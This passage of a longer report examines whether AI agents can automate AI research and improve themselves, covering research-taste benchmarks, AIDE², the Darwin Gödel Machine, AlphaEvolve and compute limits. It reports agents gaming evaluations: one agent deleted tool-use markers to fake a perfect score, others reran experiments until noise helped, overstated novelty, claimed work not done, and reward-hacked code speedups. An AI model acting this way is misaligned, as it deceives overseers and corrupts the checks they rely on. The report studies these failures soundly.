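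A more ambitious test came from Anthropic in April 2026. Its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with one another, closed 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

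The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of relative skill, but it illustrates the throughput view well, since the agents' computing cost only about $18,000. Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

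#### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the part of taste that two of the interviewees thought was the real obstacle. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and had an AI system predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a paper-search tool with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could not have contained the answer.

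Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 experts in language processing, in five groups of five. On 45 pairs from the experts' own specialties, the experts' majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), which is no better than tossing a coin, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, and a difference of two pairs could easily be luck.

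The full set of 1,585 pairs gives firmer evidence that the skill is real. The system got 77% of them right, while leading general-purpose models without this training did no better than chance. It also got 63.6% right on a small set of unpublished projects, which no model could have had access to. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later reported that smaller models with this kind of training match or beat the leading general-purpose ones.

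This is a difficulty for the generality view, because a component of research taste came from narrow practice rather than from more general intelligence. But it is only one component, since somebody had already thought of both ideas, worked them out in detail and considered them worth testing.

#### Designing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn's test, from October 2026, covers more of the process. They set eight AI research problems and separated taste from programming skill by dividing the work between two AIs. The Researcher decided which experiments to run, and the Coder, which was always the same model, wrote the code and reported the results. They also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading companies and universities, to take the Researcher's place. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

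The measure was how much computing the Researcher needed. If the best expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and a model takes 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly because of the experts' pay. In December 2025 the best models were still well below the human standard.

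On this test at least, a model designs experiments more efficiently than good human researchers do. Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined methods from published papers, some modified a published method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent such a component, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people.

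In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 showed one weakness in judging results: it rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second version in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant on so few problems, and the human standard still came from the original, easier version. The sceptics would still predict such a drop, because researchers at AI companies usually have to build their own measures of progress.

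To test models' research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

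Anthropic had chosen moments when the human went wrong, so it also tested 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions beat the human's move in only about 20% of those. A researcher who always took the model's advice would recover from some mistakes but replace many good decisions with worse ones, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen. The test supports using a model for a second opinion, but not yet for leading an investigation.

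### Open-ended research

The evidence is much less favourable when an agent has to turn a broad question into finished research. The best-known success is The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that goes from an idea to a complete paper. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The results appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story. In that story, Kapoor said that full automation of open-ended research was still a long way off.

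One success in three is weak evidence, partly because peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

For a stricter test, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers to grade the papers that the agents had written on the same questions. On a scale of 1 to 6, the researchers gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1, both clear rejections. They considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and settled for less interesting claims. The agent working on chatbot personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.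 Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Evaluation may not be the only missing ability. The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents then qualified their claims instead of redesigning the work. Recognizing a bad paper did not lead to a better one in this case, which suggests that a "bootstrapping level" based on ranking answers would not be enough. However, the reviewer never saw a good paper, so it might have rejected anything.

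Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team also acknowledges that several of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a repeat of one project with an OpenAI model and different agent software failed in much the same ways.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI test that was scored numerically rather than by graders' opinions. Two AI agents had to invent a post-training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The better agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran. Newer models that appeared to have learned about the published method in training still couldn't match its results,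 so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

Both of the original agents also reran nearly identical training until random variation gave them a better score, and presented their methods as more novel than they were. Agents report dishonestly in other fields too. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, mostly in the physical sciences. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the topics, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records.

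This matters for throughput, because if an expert has to check every result from scratch, running more copies mostly produces more checking.

### Abilities that few tests reach

There is less evidence about choosing which problem to work on than about any other part of research taste. People chose the problem in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, in Anthropic's safety project and in PostTrainBench. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a rare direct test from political science, compared models with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. That fits the pattern in AI research, though whether a political science question is good is more a matter of opinion than whether a training method is faster.

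Coordination among AI agents has been tested on a large scale once, in an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They checked results well when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory where the experiment began, 20 openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it, a much better record of honesty than agents showed in Owen and Bye's test. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a more varied community would find.

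Hardly anyone has tested agents on projects that last for months, and even the six days that Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues allowed is longer than usual. Tests of learning on the job are only beginning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly measures progress within a single problem, not whether what an agent learns on one problem helps it with the next. An Epoch AI experiment with a complex board game hints that leading models struggle with this. They kept notes on the lessons from each game, but after 30 games they were playing no better.

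A human researcher who learned as little from experience as current AI models do would never become a senior one. AI companies can partly make up for this by training a new model on records of what the old one did. But this learning happens only when the company trains again, and people still have to decide which lessons are worth keeping.

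## Have systems without general intelligence already improved AI?

Several systems with nothing like human-level general intelligence have improved AI, and the first attempts date from the early 1980s. In nearly all of them, a program repeatedly proposes a change, runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps the change if the score is good enough. People choose the problem and write the scoring rule, so the program doesn't need most of the judgement that agents lack in open-ended research.

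### Searches with no language model

Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, built EURISKO to discover heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so one heuristic could rewrite another. Lenat used it to design fleets for the space war game Traveller, and the fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. He steered the program as it ran, and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

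Then useful new heuristics stopped appearing. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of the early success of EURISKO's predecessor to a lucky match between mathematics and the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful concept. Further from that starting point, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat came to think that a program needs a huge store of everyday knowledge before it can discover much by itself, and he spent the following decades building such a store by hand.

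Neural architecture search had the more modest aim of finding a better layout for a neural network, the kind of system behind modern AI. In the version that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published in 2016, a small network proposed layouts. The computer trained a network with each layout and rewarded the proposer according to that network's accuracy on new images. The search tried 12,800 layouts using 800 chips, and the best had an error rate of 3.65% on a standard test, 0.09 percentage points lower than the closest human design. Later versions did better, but people still chose the building blocks, and other researchers found that picking randomly among good building blocks worked nearly as well. Human researchers designed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

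Google's AlphaChip, published in 2021, arranges the parts of a computer chip. It places them one at a time and receives a reward at the end for short wires and little congestion. Google reported that it finished in under six hours a job that takes engineers months, and has used it on several generations of its own AI chips. Outside researchers disputed whether it beats older placement software, and Google rejected their criticism. AlphaChip did not stall as EURISKO did, but it does only one step of chip design and leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

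Architecture search and AlphaChip therefore made useful contributions to AI even though neither had broad abilities. But each could only try the kinds of changes that people had defined in advance, so its gains were limited to one component.

### Speeding up the code that trains a model

A language model loosens that restriction, because it can propose a change to almost any program. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses one inside an evolutionary search. In the procedure that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other code. The system then prompts the model to modify some of the programs found so far. It compiles and runs the new programs, and adds the best correct ones to the database it draws on for the next prompt. The ranking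 also gives some weight to variety, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea too early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the model as the source of mutations.

Google applied AlphaEvolve to scheduling in its data centres, circuit design and other engineering problems. The application most relevant to self-improvement was training Google's Gemini models, which takes an enormous number of matrix multiplications. Each multiplication is split into tiles that suit the chip. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tiles that made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so the system sped up the training of the models it runs on.

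One such gain can shorten training only slightly. Code that runs 23% faster finishes in 1 ÷ 1.23, or about 81%, of the original time, which saves 19%. If that shortened the whole of training by 1%, the code must have taken up only about a twentieth of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. On a 90-day training run, the actual 1% saving comes to about 22 hours.

People also do more of the work than a short description of AlphaEvolve suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the system's use in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions.

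### Agents that rewrite agents

AlphaEvolve changed code that Gemini's training depends on, but not its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine does edit its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with a simple coding agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round went as follows:

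1. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the logs of its own attempts at a coding test and proposed one new feature.
3. It wrote that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent took the test, beginning with ten tasks and moving on to more if it did well.
5. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

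A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and in a separate run from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Many of the improvements were ones any programmer would want. For instance, the agent learned to replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. The archive mattered because the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

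Some of the gain was specific to the test the agent evolved on. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred much better, raising the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%.

AIDE², from the start-up Weco, uses one research agent to improve another. Weco announced it in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in September. The inner agent receives some code and a measure of quality, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent. After each rewrite, the system runs the new inner agent on a range of AI engineering tasks and grades its solutions on data that the inner agent never sees. It keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget,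 so a better grade has to come from spending it more effectively.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the agent Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The best agent spreads its effort over five strategies, whereas the original always built on its highest-scoring attempt. It also works from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for attempts.

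Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four tests that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Test | Starting agent | After eight days | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
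| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The new agent is clearly ahead of the human-built one on the programming contests. Its lead on the two machine-learning tests is small enough to be chance. The large difference in the weather result is uncertain because it comes from one task that each agent attempted three times, and the human-built agent's results varied widely.

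Comparing eight days with two years also overstates the machine's achievement. The outer agent that proposed every rewrite was the human-built agent itself, running on Claude Opus 4.7, so the two years of engineering helped produce the result as well as setting the standard for judging it.

### A score that is hard to game

Weco tells users of its commercial optimizer that they only need to be able to express "better" as a number. Much research does not meet that requirement. Anthropic had its agents study how weak models can supervise strong ones, partly because software can grade the results. It says this is not true of most current AI safety research. 虎嗅网 says self-improvement loops worked first in fields such as mathematics and code because those fields have clear scoring.

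The score must also remain a good measure of the goal as a program raises it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* identifies reward hacking, in which an agent improves its score on a proxy without getting closer to the actual goal, as a central way for these loops to fail. Something similar had already happened in EURISKO, where one heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics responsible for other valuable discoveries.

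The Darwin Gödel Machine is a modern example of a system that gamed its own evaluation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and scored each new agent with a check that relied on markers the software logged whenever an agent actually used a tool. One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, but it had done so by removing the markers, against its instructions. It still made imaginary tool calls, which the check could no longer detect. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. A system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have selected the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when they didn't.

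The main defence in AIDE² is also to keep secret the score that decides whether a rewrite is accepted. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores the inner agent could see. Without the secret score, many of these would have been mistaken for improvements.

To measure reward hacking directly, Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up pieces of code that run on AI chips, then used each piece in training a real model to see whether the speedup held. They counted a case as reward hacking if more than half of the speedup disappeared or the code crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The fall is encouraging because the loop never selected for less reward hacking, but the final agent still did it in nearly a third of cases.

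The final agent also contained a patch for a fault in one task's scoring program, which crashed whenever any test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. But an agent that can repair its scoring program could presumably also change it to raise its own score.

A good benchmark score can mislead even when no agent has tampered with anything. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports seeing "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment". In R-Zero, a system where a model sets its own questions and supplies its own answers, the answers become less reliable as the process goes on, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then plateau at a level that depends on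 how good the system is and how well it measures improvement.

### Do language models bring general intelligence in by the back door?

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all use language models trained on an enormous range of human writing. An opponent of the throughput view can therefore object that these systems don't show that self-improving AI can do without generality, because each one runs a broad model inside a narrow loop.

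The history partly supports this objection. By Lenat's own account, EURISKO stalled because it lacked background knowledge, and architecture search could only rearrange pieces that people had given it. Language models contain a lot of knowledge about programming and many other subjects, and with them the same basic loop can improve things as varied as chip code and weather models. Zhang and colleagues also accept that their system is limited by the model it runs on, whose weights never changed.

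However, a system can have breadth without human-level general intelligence. The starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine failed four-fifths of its SWE-bench tasks, and the inner agents in AIDE² used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model. Neither system's agents had human-level general intelligence, yet each took part in a loop that produced better agents. These systems support the view that improving AI takes some breadth once the changes go beyond a single component, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that a system must reach the human level in every area before it can contribute.

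A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On the programming contests, Srikanth and colleagues gave each agent a budget of $20 per run. Gemini 3 Flash with the improved harness scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the original harness scored 1,796. But on the machine-learning contests, where Fable 5 did best, the new harness made no clear difference to its score. These two benchmarks are not enough to show whether many attempts by a weaker system can replace a more able one in general.

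These loops have made the language model's training slightly faster and the software around it considerably better, but none has produced the model itself. People developed the models and decided what the loops should work on. Der Spiegel (2026) likewise reports that when AI companies use AI to write code, humans still decide which part of the code to improve.

### Improving the improver

When one AI agent improves another, it's easy to confuse improving the second agent with getting better at making improvements. AlphaEvolve's faster training code is a better product, but it doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding more fast code. It might help AlphaEvolve indirectly by letting Google train the next Gemini a little sooner.

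The eight-day run of AIDE² also improved a product, although the product was a research agent. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the agent proposing the rewrites never changed. So even a perfect result could not have shown that the proposing agent was getting better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because each new agent can go on to modify itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing its own code. They compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version's progress soon tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. This is decent evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements than the first. But the first agent was deliberately basic, so the comparison does not show whether the gain would continue from a strong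 starting point. The system also used a fixed procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and gave it the outer agent's job. That agent and the human-built one each made three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same inner agent. The self-improved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built one with 0.782. The self-improved agent seemed to get near its final level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to rule out luck, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

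According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco claims to have reached the first level of its own scale for self-improvement, "Net Positive", which requires a sustained improvement that beats a fair human standard at a fixed cost. It doesn't claim the second, "Ignition", which requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements than its predecessor, and it doesn't believe the current system is near an intelligence explosion.

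In their September 2026 survey, Wu, Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. They found that some systems had become better at making improvements in limited settings, but they found no reliable acceleration. The survey compares studies by whether they used independent tests, controlled for resources, checked that the gains carried over to other problems and followed the system through several rounds. Wu, Wen and colleagues identify the quality of feedback and interference between separate updates as central constraints.

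A convincing demonstration would probably have to replace the improver several times in succession, with a constant budget and a final test that no stage had optimized for. That would be expensive. Weco's comparison covered a single replacement, and Srikanth and colleagues decided that the extra runs needed to settle even that one would cost too much.

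## How much research could machines do by never resting?

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time researcher works about 40 of them. An AI agent that runs at human speed without stopping works 4.2 times as many hours, before counting any gain from faster work or extra copies. If only output mattered and checking the agent's work took no effort, the agent would match the researcher with just 24% of its hours producing usable work.

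### What checking costs

Checking an agent's work can use up the whole advantage of never resting. Suppose 40% of the 168 hours an agent works each week produce something usable. That gives 67 useful hours and 101 wasted ones. If a person needs 15 minutes to find out that an hour's work is worthless, checking the wasted hours takes about 25 hours that the person could have spent on research. The net gain is about 42 hours a week, or roughly one researcher's working week.

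In general, if *p* is the share of the agent's hours that are usable and *c* is the number of hours people spend checking for each wasted hour, the net gain in hours a week is 168 × (*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)). The table gives the results. A negative number means that people spend more time checking than the agent's usable work is worth.

| Usable share | 5 minutes' checking | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
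|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 0 | −34 | −101 |
| 40% | 59 | 42 | 17 | −34 |
| 60% | 95 | 84 | 67 | 34 |
| 80% | 132 | 126 | 118 | 101 |

With 15 minutes of checking, the agent matches a researcher at a success rate of 39% and is worth nothing at 20%. If finding a mistake takes as long as the work did, the agent needs a 62% success rate to match a researcher. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is worth more than two researchers in every column.

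These figures overstate the agent's net gain, because people can't tell which hours were wasted until they check the work. If they spend 15 minutes on every hour of work, good or bad, the net gain in the first example falls from 42 hours to 25, and the agent needs a success rate of 49% to match a researcher. But the comparison also favors the researcher by treating all 40 of their hours as usable, although people also spend weeks on ideas that fail.

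Real success rates vary widely by task. Agents at OpenAI now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, as Udinmwen reported in November. If the same share of an agent's hours were usable, it would provide a net 55 hours of work a week, after subtracting 15 minutes of checking for each wasted hour. At the 79% success rate for checking training runs, the net would be about 124 hours, and at the roughly 25% rate for writing complex code to run models, it would be about 10. The share of tasks completed is only a rough guide to the share of usable hours, but the same agent could plausibly replace three people at checking training runs and only a quarter of a person at writing that code.

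The factor of 4.2 also assumes that the agent can keep working when nobody is at work. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose an agent needs an answer from a person after every four hours of work. Beyond the 40-hour working week, it can do only four hours each weeknight and four over the weekend before it gets stuck, for a total of 60 hours a week instead of 168. Its owner can fill the remaining hours with another task, but the first project makes no progress until someone answers.

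Continuous work is most valuable when each step depends on the one before, because extra copies can't speed up such work. A chain of reasoning and coding that takes 1,000 hours would take a person 25 weeks at 40 hours a week, and an agent running nonstop at the same speed about six weeks. For work that copies can share, the number of copies matters far more than how many hours a week each one works.

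### How many copies could one company run?

Estimates of the number of copies usually start from tokens, the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. A company's chips can generate a limited number of tokens a day. Dividing that number by the tokens an agent needs to do the work a person does in a day gives the number of workers the chips could replace.

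Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI made this calculation in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). They estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day by combining two methods. One started from the chips that ran its models, by their estimate equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. The other started from ChatGPT's traffic of about four billion messages a day.

They also estimated the number of tokens in a human working day in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 80 million people. The second uses the number of tokens an AI needs for the same work, which may be far higher. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the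 estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Their combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covers only tasks that AI can already do.

Chan and colleagues apply the same method to AI research:

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The central estimate is 20 million agents. Each agent could need ten times more or fewer tokens than assumed, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

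The calculation already includes night work, because it divides a full day's tokens by the tokens for an eight-hour day. Multiplying the result by 4.2 would count the nights twice. The calculation leaves out only weekends, and including them would multiply the result by 1.4.

The biggest assumption is that an AI with expert-level research ability would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If it reached that level only by generating a hundred times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from 20 million researcher-days of work every day to 200,000. The estimate also ignores checking. With the success rate and checking time from the invented example, checking 20 million researcher-days of work every day would keep more than four million people busy. The agents would have to be much more reliable than in that example, or be able to check one another.

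Both numbers in the division are out of date. The 500,000 tokens per researcher-day come from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks published in 2024, when agents were much weaker. OpenAI has since reported that median output-token use in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Part of that rise must come from researchers giving agents more to do, so it doesn't show how many tokens a day's work now takes, but today's agents probably use far more tokens on a long task than those in 2024.

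The supply of tokens has also grown. Google's products process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 10¹⁴ a day, according to the company's *I/O 2026* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that outside developers' part of this traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 4.6 × 10¹³ a day. These totals can include text that a model only reads. The technology news site The Decoder argued that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort, not practical value.

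Spending gives a rough check that doesn't depend on counting tokens. In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. The average was therefore at least $940. Since the research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, an agent-workday, or eight hours of an agent's time, cost at least $300. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. It estimated that 44% of OpenAI's chips were running models in 2025. If the same share of the 2026 spending pays for running models, OpenAI has about $60 million a day to run them, which buys at most 200,000 agent-workdays at list prices.

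This is a hundredth of the central estimate by Chan and colleagues. List prices include a profit, so OpenAI could run more agents than that, and an agent may do more or less work in eight hours than a person. Even so, the check suggests that for 2026's agents, the true number is closer to the bottom of their range than to the middle, and may be below the range.

A company would also have to turn customers away to use all of its capacity for research. But even a tenth of the lower estimate would be 20,000 workers, several times the research staff of any AI company, although many copies might duplicate one another's work.

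### Experiments need chips too

AI research needs computing power both to run the AI workers (inference compute) and to run their experiments (experiment compute). Adding workers does not increase experiment compute, and may reduce it if the workers run on the same chips.

If a typical experiment used 1,000 chips for three days, a company with 100,000 chips for experiments could run 100 at once and finish about 33 a day. With 1,000 researchers, each could start an experiment about once a month. With 20 million agents, the company would still finish about 33 a day, and each agent would get a turn about once in 1,600 years. The agents could spend the time choosing experiments more carefully, but beyond some point they would have little new evidence to think about.

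Companies already use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models, and other research.

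OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. The company's supply of chips also grew a lot over that period, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

A shortage of chips doesn't prevent a machine from matching a human researcher, who has to wait for the same chips. It does matter for self-sustaining acceleration, which must happen without new hardware. Some models of an intelligence explosion omit this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, explicitly excludes limits on computing for experiments and training, and covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

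### Can labour replace computing power?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the behaviour of AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between research computing and labour. This is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1%. Labour can largely replace computing if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other.

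Their model combines computing *K* and labour *L* into research effort *F*:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much computing counts relative to labour. Suppose the weights are equal, and labour rises from one unit to 100 while computing stays at one. With σ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With σ = 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and even infinite labour could not more than double it.

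If σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion without new hardware could happen only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, they think such an explosion is at least possible, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the rental price of computing and the amount used for research. They then looked at how computing per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to people.

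#### Two answers from the same data

In one version of the model, a researcher needs raw computing power. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee. This is what we would expect if companies could easily replace labour with computing, and the estimate of σ, which measures how easily they can do so, is 2.58.

The other version assumes that a researcher needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. If the price of computing halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, for example, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if their researchers could not do without these experiments. The estimate in this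 version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and we can't tell from the data whether they do. Whitfill and Wu note that the version with raw computing power relies on better data. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. That version is also unreliable because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing in a different way.

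The version with large experiments has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, a company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Their staff numbers also include employees who aren't researchers, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

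A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, called these findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Companies could save money by using AI agents as the labour. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

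### Ways round a shortage of chips

The most obvious way around the limit is to run smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size predict what will happen at full size, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. According to Whitfill and Wu, however, such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It raises the limit on progress without removing it, so agents would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests as the largest models grew.

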